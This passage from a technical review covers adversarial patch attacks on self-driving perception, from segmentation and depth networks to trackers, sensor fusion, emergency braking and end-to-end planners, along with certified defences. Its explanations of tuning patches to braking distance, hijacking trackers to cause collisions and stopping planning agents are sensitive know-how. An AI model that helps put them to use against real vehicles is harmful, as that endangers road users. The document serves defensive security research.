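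OpenPilot would be a good system for filling this gap, because its network outputs both the lane lines and the distance to the lead vehicle from the same images. Chen and colleagues measured only the distance. A fairer test would use patterns of equal area, put the same effort into optimising some against lanes and others against distance, and record both outputs for every pattern. Researchers could then calculate how far the car would drift sideways and how much later it would brake.

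## Why a small patch can change a large part of the output

A patch replaces only the pixels it covers, yet the simulated manhole cover caused large depth errors over an area 2.3 times its own size. This is possible because a network calculates each output value from a whole region of the image, its receptive field. The explanation has three steps:

1. A patch can affect every feature whose receptive field overlaps it.
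2. Tasks that rely on context, such as judging a van's distance from the road around it, need wide receptive fields.
3. A patch can therefore change the output of these tasks far beyond its own edges.

The first step follows from the way networks calculate. Most of the evidence for the other two comes from semantic segmentation.

### How far a patch can reach

In a convolutional network, each value depends on a small neighbourhood of values in the layer below, so the region of the image that affects it grows with every layer. In ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, this region reaches 483 by 483 pixels for each local feature, the set of values for one position in the image (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020, *PatchGuard*). With the example camera used earlier, that region is 6.4 metres wide at a distance of 20 metres, enough to include a van and about two metres on either side.

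If a patch is p pixels wide and the receptive field is r pixels wide, the patch can affect features centred anywhere in a square of this width:

p + r − 1

A panel one metre across on a van 30 metres ahead is 50 pixels wide and covers about 0.1% of an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. It can affect features in 0.2% of the image if the network's receptive field is 17 pixels wide, and in 14% if the field is 483 pixels wide.

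This is an upper limit, because a feature depends far more on the centre of its field than on the edges. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues make this point, and their results support it. They put a patch covering 3% of the pixels on photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 normally processes these at 224 by 224 pixels, so the patch lay within the field of nearly every feature. They then worked out which label each local feature would give by itself, and found that the patch raised the share of wrong labels only from 59.9% to 84.4%. In depth networks, too, patches affect less of the output than they could. Yamanaka and colleagues mapped the areas of the output that a patch could affect, but the errors their patches caused stayed close to the patch.

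The patch still made ResNet-50 mislabel 99.9% of the photographs, partly because the network averages its local features, so a few extreme values can outweigh the rest. Suppose it averages scores from 49 positions, and each position gives the correct label 5 points and a wrong label none. If a patch raises the wrong label's score to 60 at five positions, that label averages 6.1 points and wins. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues found that patches do create such extremely high scores.

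### Segmentation networks that use context

Segmentation shows a patch's reach more directly, because every pixel is labeled and researchers can measure how far from the patch the labels change. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) attacked five networks on street images of 512 by 1,024 pixels. They added faint noise only to static areas, such as road and buildings, and tried to make the networks label vehicles and other moving objects as background. They then kept the noise at least 50, 100 or 150 pixels away from any such object.

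The table shows the share of targeted pixels that received the attacker's label. The search stopped at 90%, so the highest values could have been higher. The second column gives the overlap between predicted and true areas when there is no attack, averaged over all classes.

| Network | Overlap without attack | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 66% | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
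| DRN | 64% | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 67% | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 73% | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 72% | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

FCN is an early design that uses little distant context. PSPNet adds summaries of large regions, while PSANet and DANet let each position use features from the whole image. All four networks share the same ResNet feature extractor, so FCN's receptive field is probably hundreds of pixels wide too. Yet noise 100 pixels away had no effect on FCN. The nominal width of the receptive field therefore seems to matter less than how much weight the network gives to distant features.

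Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to these attacks. Their results fit a narrower claim better, that networks which use more context are more sensitive. Compared with FCN, DANet is only one point more accurate and DRN is two points less accurate, but noise 50 pixels away affected both much more than it affected FCN.

The noise in this test could cover all the static areas beyond the minimum distance, far more than a patch would cover. The researchers also tried a single rectangular pattern, about twice as wide as it was high, in the centre of the image. When it covered 2.3% of the image, it changed 60% of PSANet's labels, 11% of PSPNet's and 4% of FCN's. When it covered 9%, it changed 90%, 83% and 18%, respectively. All these attacks were digital.

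### Attention spreads the effect

Many newer networks use attention, which lets each position in the image take information from other positions. In simplified form, the result for position i is:

yᵢ = Σⱼ mᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the information from position j, and mᵢⱼ is its weight at position i. The weights at each position add up to 1, so a patch with a weight of 0.8 at every position would supply most of the information everywhere in the image.

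In *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put a 150 by 150 pixel patch in the lower right corner of each image to try to make the network replace its whole output with labels they had chosen. The overlap with those labels was 6% for a network without attention, 29% for one with attention within local windows and 75% for one with attention across the whole image.

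Those three networks also differ in other ways, but further tests help separate the effect of attention from that of the rest of the design. A transformer-style network that uses simple pooling instead of attention reached an overlap of 10%. A convolutional network with added global attention reached 40%, compared with 7% for one without it. Capping the attention weights and dropping some at random lowered the attacker's overlap by up to about 20 points in networks with global attention and 10 in those with local attention. Since changing the attention made the attack less effective, attention is probably a cause of the vulnerability.

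Wide context doesn't always make a network easier to attack. Yuan and colleagues cite a result in which classifiers with global attention were more robust than those with local attention to faint noise across the whole image. They suggest that a classifier can get the right answer from whichever part of the image still has usable information, whereas segmentation has to label every pixel correctly.

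### Fast networks for driving

A self-driving car needs networks that can process images as fast as its camera captures them. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) tested six convolutional networks designed for speed and a transformer, SegFormer. They designed a patch for each network and placed it in the centre of street images, covering 1.9% of the pixels.

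SegFormer's overlap score was 81% with a random pattern and 45% with a patch designed for it. Five of the convolutional networks lost 3.5 to 13 points with patches designed for them. In the example images, the wrong labels stayed near the patch in the convolutional networks but spread to distant parts of the image in SegFormer.

BiSeNetV2 is an exception to this pattern. It is a convolutional network, but its score fell from 68% to 30%, slightly more than SegFormer's did. A network without attention can therefore also lose much of its score.

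The patches hardly transferred to other networks. No patch lowered another network's score by more than a quarter of a point beyond what a random pattern did, even between three versions of the same design. A wide receptive field may let a patch affect distant parts of the output, but these attackers could exploit this only in a network they knew. However, they designed each patch on a single network, and patches designed on several detectors at once have transferred much better.

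### Does the form of the output matter?

Depth estimation and lane detection might also be exposed because they output distances and curves instead of labels. A classifier has a margin of safety:

margin = score of the correct label − highest score of any other label

A patch changes the predicted label only if it pushes the correct label's score below another label's. A distance estimate has no such threshold, so even a small change in the features can shift it slightly. If this difference matters, it should help attackers most in lane centering, where a small but sustained error can be enough.

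This argument is still a conjecture, and some researchers have found the opposite. In *Monocular Depth Estimators*, Mathew, Patra and Mathew (2020) write that networks with numerical outputs, especially those that estimate depth, are "much more difficult to attack" than networks for classification and detection. They found that standard attacks, which alter a network's final output, had limited effect on depth networks, so they designed one that corrupts the internal features instead.

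Their patches worked on all six networks they tested. A patch covering about 0.5% of the image raised the typical depth error (root mean square error) by 7% to 23%, and one covering about 2% raised it by 26% to 54%. These errors are averages over the image, so they don't show how far the damage spread. The researchers didn't try the same attack on a classifier, so they didn't directly test their claim that depth is harder to attack.

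Both views could be right. Small errors in a distance estimate may be easier to cause than large ones, so which output is more exposed would depend on how large an error the attacker needs.

Other results suggest that the form of the output matters less than the network's design. Segmentation networks output labels, yet a patch in one corner could change most of them. Among the four lane networks that Sato and Chen compared, the car drifted least with PolyLaneNet, which outputs a curve directly. A better test would be to train the same network twice, once to output distance as a number and once to choose between distance ranges, and attack both versions the same way.

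### Smaller receptive fields as a defence

Narrower receptive fields should limit how far the effect of a patch spreads. The PatchGuard defence therefore uses a classifier with small receptive fields, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. It then detects features with suspiciously high scores and ignores them. An attacker can avoid detection by keeping the scores low, but then the patch has little effect.

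Limiting a network to small receptive fields lowers its accuracy. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues cite a network with a receptive field of 17 by 17 pixels that roughly matched AlexNet, a 2012 network, on ImageNet. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also lists lower accuracy on ordinary images as a drawback of this approach.

Small receptive fields would probably harm depth estimation even more. With the example camera, a field 17 pixels wide covers only 23 centimetres of a van 20 metres ahead. The van's tyres are 97.5 pixels below the horizon, so no feature could include both the tyres and the horizon and use the distance between them. If a later layer combined the two positions, its receptive field would be wide again, and a patch could again change distant parts of the output.

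### Masks and certificates

Other defences keep the wide receptive field and hide parts of the image. Some come with a certificate, a proof that no patch up to a given size, whatever its pattern or position, can change the output for a particular image.

PatchCleanser (2022), one of the best-known of these defences, covers parts of the image with blank squares called masks. The masks overlap so that at least one completely hides any patch of the permitted size. PatchCleanser runs the classifier once with each mask and, if all the labels match, outputs that label. Otherwise, it tests each minority label by adding every possible second mask, and accepts the label only if it never changes. If no minority label passes, it outputs the majority label.

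An image is certified if the classifier labels the unpatched version correctly under every pair of masks. If someone then adds a patch, the mask that hides it gives the correct label, and that label stays the same whichever second mask the software adds. A wrong label from any other mask fails this test, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. The final output is therefore correct.

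According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of ImageNet images correctly without a patch and certified the correct label for 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), Saxena, Verma and colleagues found that it did much worse on German traffic signs, certifying 1.7% of images with a small network and 4.8% with ResNet-50 against a patch covering 2.4% of the image.

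Signs are a problem for this method because a single mask can hide the digits or symbol in the middle. In the small network, a mask at the edge caused an error rate of about 3%, while each of the four central masks caused one of 50% to 59%. None of the 651 speed limit images got a certificate, since 30, 50 and 80 signs look the same without their digits.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images with pairs of masks, often with one near the centre. This raised the certified share to 53.5% for the small network and 60.0% for ResNet-50. But on images without a patch, ResNet-50 with this training and the defence was 93.7% accurate, compared with 99.2% for the normally trained network without a defence.

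The guarantee covers only small patches. On a 0.75-metre sign that fills the image, the largest patch it covers would be about 12 centimetres square. The smaller patch in the benchmark of real street signs was 25 centimetres square, which is too large for the guarantee to apply. The defence also assumes that a detector has already found the sign.

This version of PatchCleanser is also slow, because it runs the classifier 36 times on an image if all the labels agree and up to 666 times if they don't. Lyu and colleagues' method uses only one round of masks and certified up to 13.4 percentage points more images than PatchCleanser, but they tested it on everyday photographs, not road signs.

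### Guarantees for objects and pixels

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) extended masking to object detection. It divides the image with vertical and horizontal lines, blanks out everything on one side of a line and runs the detector on the rest. It repeats this for each side of every line, then adds any objects the detector missed in the full image. The certificate guarantees at least one box of the correct class that overlaps the object.

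The guarantee depends heavily on where the attacker can put the patch. In one set of everyday photographs, the method certified 58.9% of objects against a patch far from the object, 46.7% against one close by and 18.0% against one on the object itself. In a harder set, the shares were 41.5%, 28.8% and 15.5%. These results assume a patch covering 1% of the image, which in a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel frame would be 144 pixels wide. A patch that size could completely hide a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, making them impossible for any method to detect.

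ObjectSeeker protects only against attacks that hide objects. It adds boxes but never removes the ones detected in the full image, so it can't get rid of a false object.

*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) offers two kinds of guarantee. *Certified recovery* guarantees the correct label despite a patch, while *certified detection* guarantees an alert if a patch changes the label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified detection to images that a network misclassifies or labels differently under different masks.

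To recover the correct labels, Yatsura and colleagues make several copies of the image, each showing only some vertical strips. Image-completion software fills in the rest, the network labels each copy, and a majority vote decides each pixel's label. The simplest version uses five copies, so each shows about a fifth of the original image.

The table compares these defences. The certified share counts only correct outputs, and the last column shows the cost on images without a patch.

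| Task | Patch size | Certified share | Performance without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign classification, masked training | 2.4% | 60.0% of images | accuracy falls from 99.2% to 93.7% |
| Object detection, patch on the object | 1% | 18.0% of objects | average precision falls from 94.3% to 92.9% |
| Segmentation, recovery | 0.5% | 46.2% of pixels | overlap falls from 53.1% to 24.9% |
| Segmentation, detection only | 1% | 63.6% of pixels | labels unchanged, but false alerts on 20% of correct pixels |

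The tasks can't be ranked by their certified shares, because these count different things and assume different patch sizes. Protection reduces performance only slightly in object detection, where the detector still processes the full image, but clearly more in segmentation, where recovery has to reconstruct most of the scene from narrow strips. The recovery guarantee covered 41% of the area of large classes such as road and buildings, but an average of only 13% over all classes. The recovery method took about two seconds per image on five graphics processors, far too slow for a camera that records 20 frames per second.

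### Depth and lanes

Defences for depth estimation are harder to find. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024) reports only one known defence for a single camera, a strengthened network by Cheng and colleagues. The paper's patches affected this network less than the original one, but the strengthened network made considerable errors even on images without a patch.

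A certificate for depth would also need a different definition. Two slightly different masks rarely produce exactly the same distance estimate, so the software could not check whether all the answers agree. The certificate would have to guarantee a range, for example that no patch can change the estimate by more than two metres. A useful range would depend on the distance and the car's speed.

Patch size is a serious problem for lane detection. With the example camera, the 36-metre road patch described earlier would cover about 8% of a 1,920-by-1,080 image when its near edge is seven metres away, while the main certified results above assume patches of 0.5% to 2.4%. The segmentation method could in principle protect lane networks that label every pixel, but it works poorly for small objects, and lane lines are thin. A mask large enough to hide the road patch would also hide much of the lane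 the network has to find.

### Checking whether tasks agree

Comparing the outputs of different tasks avoids running one network many times. If a patch causes errors in the detector but not in the segmentation network, their outputs will conflict about what is in the scene.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, tested this with object detection and instance segmentation, which marks the pixels of each separate object. They count a match when both networks find an object of the same class in roughly the same place. The share of matched objects is calculated for each network, and the consistency score C combines the two:

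C = 2 × C_det × C_seg / (C_det + C_seg)

A low score triggers an alert. With the best pairs of networks, the method scored an unaltered image as more consistent than an attacked one in 99.9% of comparisons. It still did so in about 95% of comparisons when the attacker knew about the check and tried to make both networks produce matching errors. The check ran at 20 frames per second.

Nearly all these tests used faint noise across the whole image, which typically disrupts many objects at once. A patch that hides one object would be much harder to notice. Suppose both networks normally find the same 20 objects and a patch makes the detector miss one. All 19 objects the detector finds still have a match, as do 19 of the 20 in the segmentation, so the score falls only from 1 to 0.97. For one pair of networks, the average score on unaltered images was just 0.91, so a drop this small would be indistinguishable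 from ordinary variation. Checking each object separately might work better than scoring the whole image.

The study included one physical test, in which a car approached a printed stop sign from 50 metres away. The pattern fooled the detector at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation network still found the sign and the software recorded an alert. This shows that the networks can produce different results for a real sign, although a test of one sign is little evidence of how often the check would work in traffic.

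Chen, Monteuuis and Petit leave depth estimation for future work. A simple check could compare a vehicle's estimated distance with the position of its tyres in the image. If the tyre position implies a distance of 20 metres on a flat road, a depth estimate of 30 metres would be suspicious. But an attacker can make two tasks produce the same false scene, as the manhole patch did when it made an empty road look blocked to both networks.

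## When a wrong output becomes a wrong manoeuvre

A patch that fools a network affects the car's driving only if the error gets past the rest of the system. Tracking software bridges short gaps in detection. Radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) may give readings that conflict with the camera's. A stored map can supply the position of a stop sign, though not that of a pedestrian or a van. The controller limits how sharply the car steers and accelerates. Automatic emergency braking can step in before a collision, and a driver may be watching the road. How much these safeguards help depends on which task the patch has fooled.

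### Five attacks and no missed stops

The stop sign tests by Wang, Luo and colleagues show how many missed detections a tracker can compensate for. To reproduce the road results in a driving simulator, the researchers randomly deleted simulated detections until the detection rate at each distance matched the rate measured on the road. They passed the remaining detections to a tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot.

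Across the five attacks, the detectors missed the sign in about 45% of frames on average. Yet the car never crossed the stop line in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

One of these attacks, a pattern by Zhao and colleagues against YOLO v3, had a success rate of 53%. As with the YOLO v2 pattern discussed earlier, this was mostly due to the detector's short range. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, so it has to detect the sign before it gets that close. Between 20 and 15 metres, the detector still found the patterned sign in 90.4% of frames.

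The car covers those five metres in 0.37 seconds, or about seven frames at 20 frames per second. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing the sign in all seven would be less than one in ten million. A tracker may need several consecutive detections to register a sign, but a detector that succeeds in nine frames out of ten will usually provide them.

The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. The stopping distance is:

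d = v² / (2 × a)

Here v is the speed and a is the deceleration. From 35 mph, a car needs about 20 metres to stop at 6 m/s², which is hard braking, but 36 metres at a gentler 3.4 m/s². Wang, Luo and colleagues tested both braking rates with a pattern made by Jia and colleagues' method to attack YOLO v5. With hard braking, the car always stopped in time. With gentle braking, it ran the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's.

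The detector found the patterned sign in only 4% of frames at 30 to 35 metres. It found the sign in 88% of frames at 20 to 25 metres, but that was too late for a car that brakes gently. Some of these failures may be due to the detector's short range, since it found an unaltered sign in only 52% of frames at 30 to 35 metres.

### Designing a pattern around the braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's physics. They optimised the patterns only for distances at which hiding the sign can change the outcome. This range starts where the detector begins to find an unaltered sign and ends at the minimum braking distance. Closer than that, the car cannot stop in time even if it detects the sign. Within the range, they weighted the sign's apparent sizes by the 1/s² rule given earlier.

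The table shows how often the car then ran the stop sign. The original patterns had scored 0% in all six cases. A dash marks speeds that the researchers left out because the car did not reliably stop even for an unaltered sign.

| Attack method and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 100% | – | – |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

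The average was 72% with both changes. Using only the realistic size weights gave 20%, and using only the narrower range gave 28%.

Slower cars were harder to fool because they can stop in a shorter distance, so the pattern has to keep hiding the sign as the car gets closer and the sign looks larger. At 35 mph, the YOLO v5 pattern only had to hide the sign until the car was about 20 metres away, and it did so in about 98% of frames between 35 and 20 metres. At 25 mph, it also had to work between 15 and 10 metres, where it succeeded in only 4% of frames. The car stopped every time with this pattern, but a smoother version raised the violation rate to 10%.

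Even an attack designed without any of this put pedestrians at risk. The original patterned T-shirt by Xu and colleagues led to a collision in 47% of simulated runs on average, and the redesigned version in 82%. For YOLO v2, however, every run with the original shirt at 30 and 35 mph already ended in a collision. Without results for a plain shirt, it is unclear how many of these collisions were due to the pattern.

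The simulation treated frames as independent, as did the formulas for a whole approach to a sign, so it may underestimate hiding attacks. On the other hand, the attackers had full knowledge of each detector, and no real car reacted to the signs.

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has since tested this kind of redesigned pattern with a camera on a moving vehicle. The printed patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres from the sign. It hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres. A car at 40 km/h needs about 10 metres to stop if it brakes hard, so it could have detected this sign in time.

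In a closed-loop simulation, the car stopped safely at an unaltered sign at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the patch, it missed more stops as its speed increased. At 40 km/h, it missed over half of them, even with the patch's brightness adjusted more than halfway towards that of its surroundings.

The same team used tracking to flag possible attacks. If a sign that the car is already tracking disappears for three frames in a row, the software runs several randomly varied versions of the detector, which a single pattern is less likely to fool. With this defence, the simulated car missed no stops at speeds up to 35 km/h. It missed a few at 40 km/h, because it sometimes had too few frames to start tracking the sign before the patch hid it.

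Running the extra detectors all the time also prevented those misses, but using ten of them slowed processing on a small onboard computer from 67 to 5 frames per second.

### Turning the tracker against the car

Trackers usually add an object only after several consecutive detections and delete it only after several consecutive misses. Apollo's settings in the stop sign tests were four detections and six misses. Some trackers keep lost objects for much longer, and some production cars remember a sign until they have passed it. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) states that a hiding attack may need to succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames to affect driving.

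An attacker can avoid this requirement by making an object appear to move instead of hiding it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) introduced this attack, called *tracker hijacking*. A patch on a vehicle makes the detector drop the correct box and report a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the vehicle's existing track and calculates that the vehicle is moving sideways. When the patch stops working, even after a single frame, the real box may be too far from the predicted position to match, so the false track continues in the wrong direction until the software deletes it.

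Suppose a patch on a parked van shifts its bounding box 10 centimetres towards the road in one frame. At 20 frames per second, the van appears to be moving at 2 metres per second. If the tracker accepts this speed and deletes lost objects after six frames, the false track moves 0.6 metres. If it keeps them for 60 frames, the track moves 6 metres, far enough to cross the lane. Keeping lost objects for longer therefore makes it harder to hide an object but can make hijacking more harmful.

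Ma and colleagues used this method to make parked vehicles seem to move into the car's path, which should cause a needless stop, and to make vehicles ahead seem to move out of it, which could cause a collision. They knew the detector but not the tracker. In digital tests on four detectors and four trackers, the attack succeeded in 98.1% of cases and needed 2.8 frames on average. An earlier hijacking attack succeeded about a quarter as often.

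The researchers then fixed a printed patch, 74 centimetres square, to the back of an ordinary saloon car and filmed it in a car park. The patch hijacked Apollo's tracker in 77.5% of the videos and worked better in bright light than indoors. In a digital comparison, patches succeeded 85% of the time in the best position but only 20% of the time in random positions.

To measure the effect on driving, the team fed the hijacked tracks into Apollo in a simulator at 20 and 40 km/h. The car stopped needlessly in 91% of runs and collided in 71%; neither happened without the attack. Needless stops may have been more common than collisions because a false obstacle stays in the object list until the tracker deletes it, whereas a real vehicle returns to the list after a few correct detections.

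This is stronger evidence than a success rate for single frames, because the tracks came from a printed patch on a real vehicle. But the videos and the driving were separate tests, so the car's movements did not change what the camera recorded. *PapMOT* (2025) also attacked trackers with physical patches, but it tested the attack on pedestrians and left driving to future work.

### Adding lidar and radar

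Lidar and radar measure distance directly, so a flat printed pattern should have little effect on them. Whether they correct a camera error depends on how the software combines their data with the camera's. Khan and colleagues distinguish *late fusion*, which combines finished detections from each sensor, from *early fusion*, which combines the sensor data before detection.

In late fusion, the outcome depends on the rule for resolving disagreements between sensors. Suppose a patch hides a van from the camera but the lidar still detects it. If the software accepts an object from either sensor, the van remains in the list. If it requires both sensors to agree, it leaves the van out. But the stricter rule protects better against false objects, because a poster of a pedestrian would have to fool both sensors.

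With early fusion, false information from the camera can corrupt the combined data. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested this by altering only the camera images fed to six networks that combine camera and lidar data, including some that merge features later but before the final detection. A patch on an object lowered its average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156, a fall of 79%. The score fell by 90% for a network that used only cameras, so lidar provided only slight protection.

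Patches on the road harmed only two of the six networks, both of them versions of a design called BEVFusion. Average precision for nearby objects fell from 82% to 35% in one and from 89% to 55% in the other. The other four networks were almost unaffected, so an attacker would need to know which kind of network the car uses.

In a physical test, the researchers photographed pedestrians with a printed patch and used the photographs to replace the front camera images in 30 recorded frames. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. But the lidar data came from the original recordings, in which other pedestrians stood in similar positions, and no vehicle was moving. The test therefore shows that a printed patch can mislead the combined network, but not whether a car would fail to brake.

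Attackers can also target several sensors at once by giving an object a misleading shape. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) did this with 3D-printed objects in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. According to the abstract, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across different objects and fusion methods, and caused a collision in every simulated run with an industry-grade driving system.

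The team also drove a car with a lidar and a camera towards a printed object that looked like a rock. According to the team's project page, *msf adv*, neither sensor's software detected the object in any frame. A person was driving, so the test measured detection, not the car's reaction.

Such an object can also hide a vehicle. *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) placed a simulated object with an optimised shape and texture on a car's roof. Two types of camera–lidar system failed to detect the car more than half the time, and the camera input contributed more to the attack's success than the lidar input. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, two small objects continuously hid a vehicle from a test car with lidar, a camera and radar.

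Newer detectors also use earlier frames, which gives them another chance to detect an object. The attack in *AdvMTO* (2026) therefore optimises an object's appearance to the camera and lidar over successive frames.

These objects are harder to make than a printed patch because their shape matters as well as their colour. Khan and colleagues found that few of the 48 attack studies they reviewed examined sensor fusion, and that real-world testing was limited. The evidence suggests that a second sensor makes an attack harder but does not guarantee protection. For some tasks, a second sensor does little to help, since radar cannot read the number on a speed limit sign.

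### Emergency braking and the driver

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, by Chen, Xiao and colleagues, gives the most direct comparison of distance and lane errors. They ran OpenPilot 0.9.7 in a driving simulator, where the car approached a slower vehicle at 50 mph. The six scenarios included sudden braking by the vehicle ahead and another car cutting in. They ran 360 simulations for each combination of safeguards, divided equally between false distances, false lane curvature and both errors together.

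The team changed the network's output by amounts taken from earlier papers rather than designing patches. The distance errors came from *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023). These errors made the vehicle ahead seem 10 metres further away when it was within 80 metres, 15 metres when it was within 25, and 38 metres when it was within 20. The curvature error was 3%, which corresponds to a change of up to 10 degrees in the steering angle. The team considered this size reasonable in light of the dirty road patch study.

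Without safeguards, every run with an error ended in an accident, either a collision or a lane departure. OpenPilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, mostly when the vehicle ahead braked suddenly, so the attack did not cause every accident. The table shows the share of accidents that each safeguard prevented.

| Safeguard | False distance | False curvature | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
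| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Emergency braking using the fooled camera | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver, command limits and braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

The large difference in the first column comes from the rule that triggers emergency braking. The system divides the distance to the vehicle ahead by the closing speed to get the *time to collision*. In this study, it starts braking when that time falls below the car's speed in metres per second divided by 3.8.

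Suppose the car is travelling at 40 mph, 18 metres behind a van travelling at 30 mph. The closing speed is 4.5 metres per second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. The system brakes because this is below the 4.7-second threshold for this speed. If a patch adds 38 metres to the estimated distance, the calculated time rises to 12.5 seconds and the system does not brake. A separate radar would still measure 18 metres.

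For false curvature, it hardly mattered which sensor the system used, because the distance to the vehicle ahead was correct in both cases. Emergency braking is not designed to keep a car in its lane. It prevented about 40% of these accidents only because the car accelerated towards the vehicle ahead and triggered the brakes before leaving the lane. All six scenarios had a vehicle ahead. On an empty road, nothing would trigger the brakes, so the 40% probably overstates the protection against lane attacks. In the real-car lane trials described earlier, emergency braking never engaged.

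The simulated drivers' reaction time mattered more for lane errors than for distance errors. With a reaction time of one second, they prevented 77.5% of accidents from false curvature, compared with 40% at 3.5 seconds. For false distances, the share fell only from 53% to 42%. These drivers followed fixed rules, such as braking after a collision warning or steering back after a lane warning. Real drivers who rely on the system may react later or not at all.

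Combining safeguards sometimes led to more accidents. When both errors occurred together, a driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but adding emergency braking and limits on the software's commands reduced this to 50–52%. Chen, Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the system giving emergency braking priority over the driver, even when steering would have worked better.

Command limits have a similar drawback. OpenPilot's normal limit on deceleration is 3.5 m/s², which keeps a false reading from making the car brake violently. But at that rate, stopping from 30 mph takes about 26 metres instead of 15 with harder braking, so the car has to detect a real obstacle sooner.

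These results suggest that false lane curvature is harder to correct than a false distance if the car has an independent sensor for emergency braking. If the braking system uses the same fooled camera, false distances are harder to correct. The results don't show which error is easier to cause with a patch, because the study assumed the attacker could already cause both. A lane attack may require covering a large area of public road, while a distance attack may require only a panel on a vehicle.

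The distance errors may also be larger than a printed patch would normally produce. In the road test by Cheng, Liang and colleagues, a patch on a real car caused an average error of 7.8 metres, compared with the 38 metres that Chen, Xiao and colleagues added at close range. With a smaller error, emergency braking that shares the camera might prevent more accidents. In the van example, an error of 7.8 metres would give a time to collision of 5.8 seconds at 18 metres, and the system would start to brake at a real distance of about 13 metres.

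Emergency braking also protects only against collisions ahead. It cannot prevent a needless stop, and it can cause one if it relies on the fooled camera. This happened when the stripes projected onto a vehicle made a real car brake. A sudden stop can lead to a rear-end collision, which Ma and colleagues give as one reason not to rely on emergency braking as the main defence.

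## Systems that plan directly from images

In some driving systems, one network turns camera images into a planned path, or directly into steering and braking, without passing object lists, depth maps or lane lines between modules. This makes it hard to say which perception task a patch has fooled, because no separate task output drives the car. Researchers can still compare how easily a patch causes a needless stop, a collision or a drift out of the lane.

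### From images to a path

Engineers train an *end-to-end planner* as a whole, often on recordings of good driving. Its first layers extract features from the images, and its last layers turn these into control commands or *waypoints*, a row of points that the car should pass through. Waypoints that are further apart mean faster driving. A conventional controller converts the waypoints into steering and acceleration.

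Other planners choose from a fixed set of possible paths. Planners built on vision-language models, which accept both images and text, describe the scene in words and recommend an action such as "brake" or "turn left".

These systems may still use distance and lane position internally. If a patch made a van's features resemble those of a more distant van, the planner might not slow down, and an observer would see the wrong path but not the distance error behind it. The distinction between these systems and modular ones isn't sharp. OpenPilot, whose lane and distance failures are described above, uses a network that also outputs a driving path.

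### Complete agents in a simulator

Fooling a planning network doesn't always make the car perform the wrong manoeuvre. Wong, Li and colleagues tested this in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), using three complete driving agents from a public competition in the CARLA simulator. Rails outputs control commands, NEAT outputs waypoints and TCP outputs both. All three use camera images and no lidar. The researchers put patches on the virtual road and left the agents' code unchanged. They used full knowledge of each network, but no knowledge of the controller or rules that process its output.

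They first tried to stop the car. For a network that outputs waypoints, they searched for the pattern that minimises:

A = Σ ‖(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖²

Here (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the position of waypoint i relative to the car. Reducing the sum pulls all the waypoints towards the car, so the controller stops the car. The attack stopped all three agents, and none of them completed its route. TCP drove past a patch of random noise and past an optimised patch whose design didn't account for changes in colour and lighting.

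A patch that makes a car stop needlessly may easily keep it stopped. The stationary car's camera keeps recording nearly the same image, with the patch still in view, so the same error can recur in every frame. A steering error, by contrast, moves the patch to a different part of the image.

The steering attacks failed against TCP and NEAT. The patches were meant to send the car into the opposite lane on a straight road, or make it miss a right turn. They changed the direction of the waypoints but hardly changed the steering commands. Both agents have a rule that compares the direction of the waypoints with the direction of the next point on a GPS route. If the two differ too much, the agent steers towards the GPS point instead.

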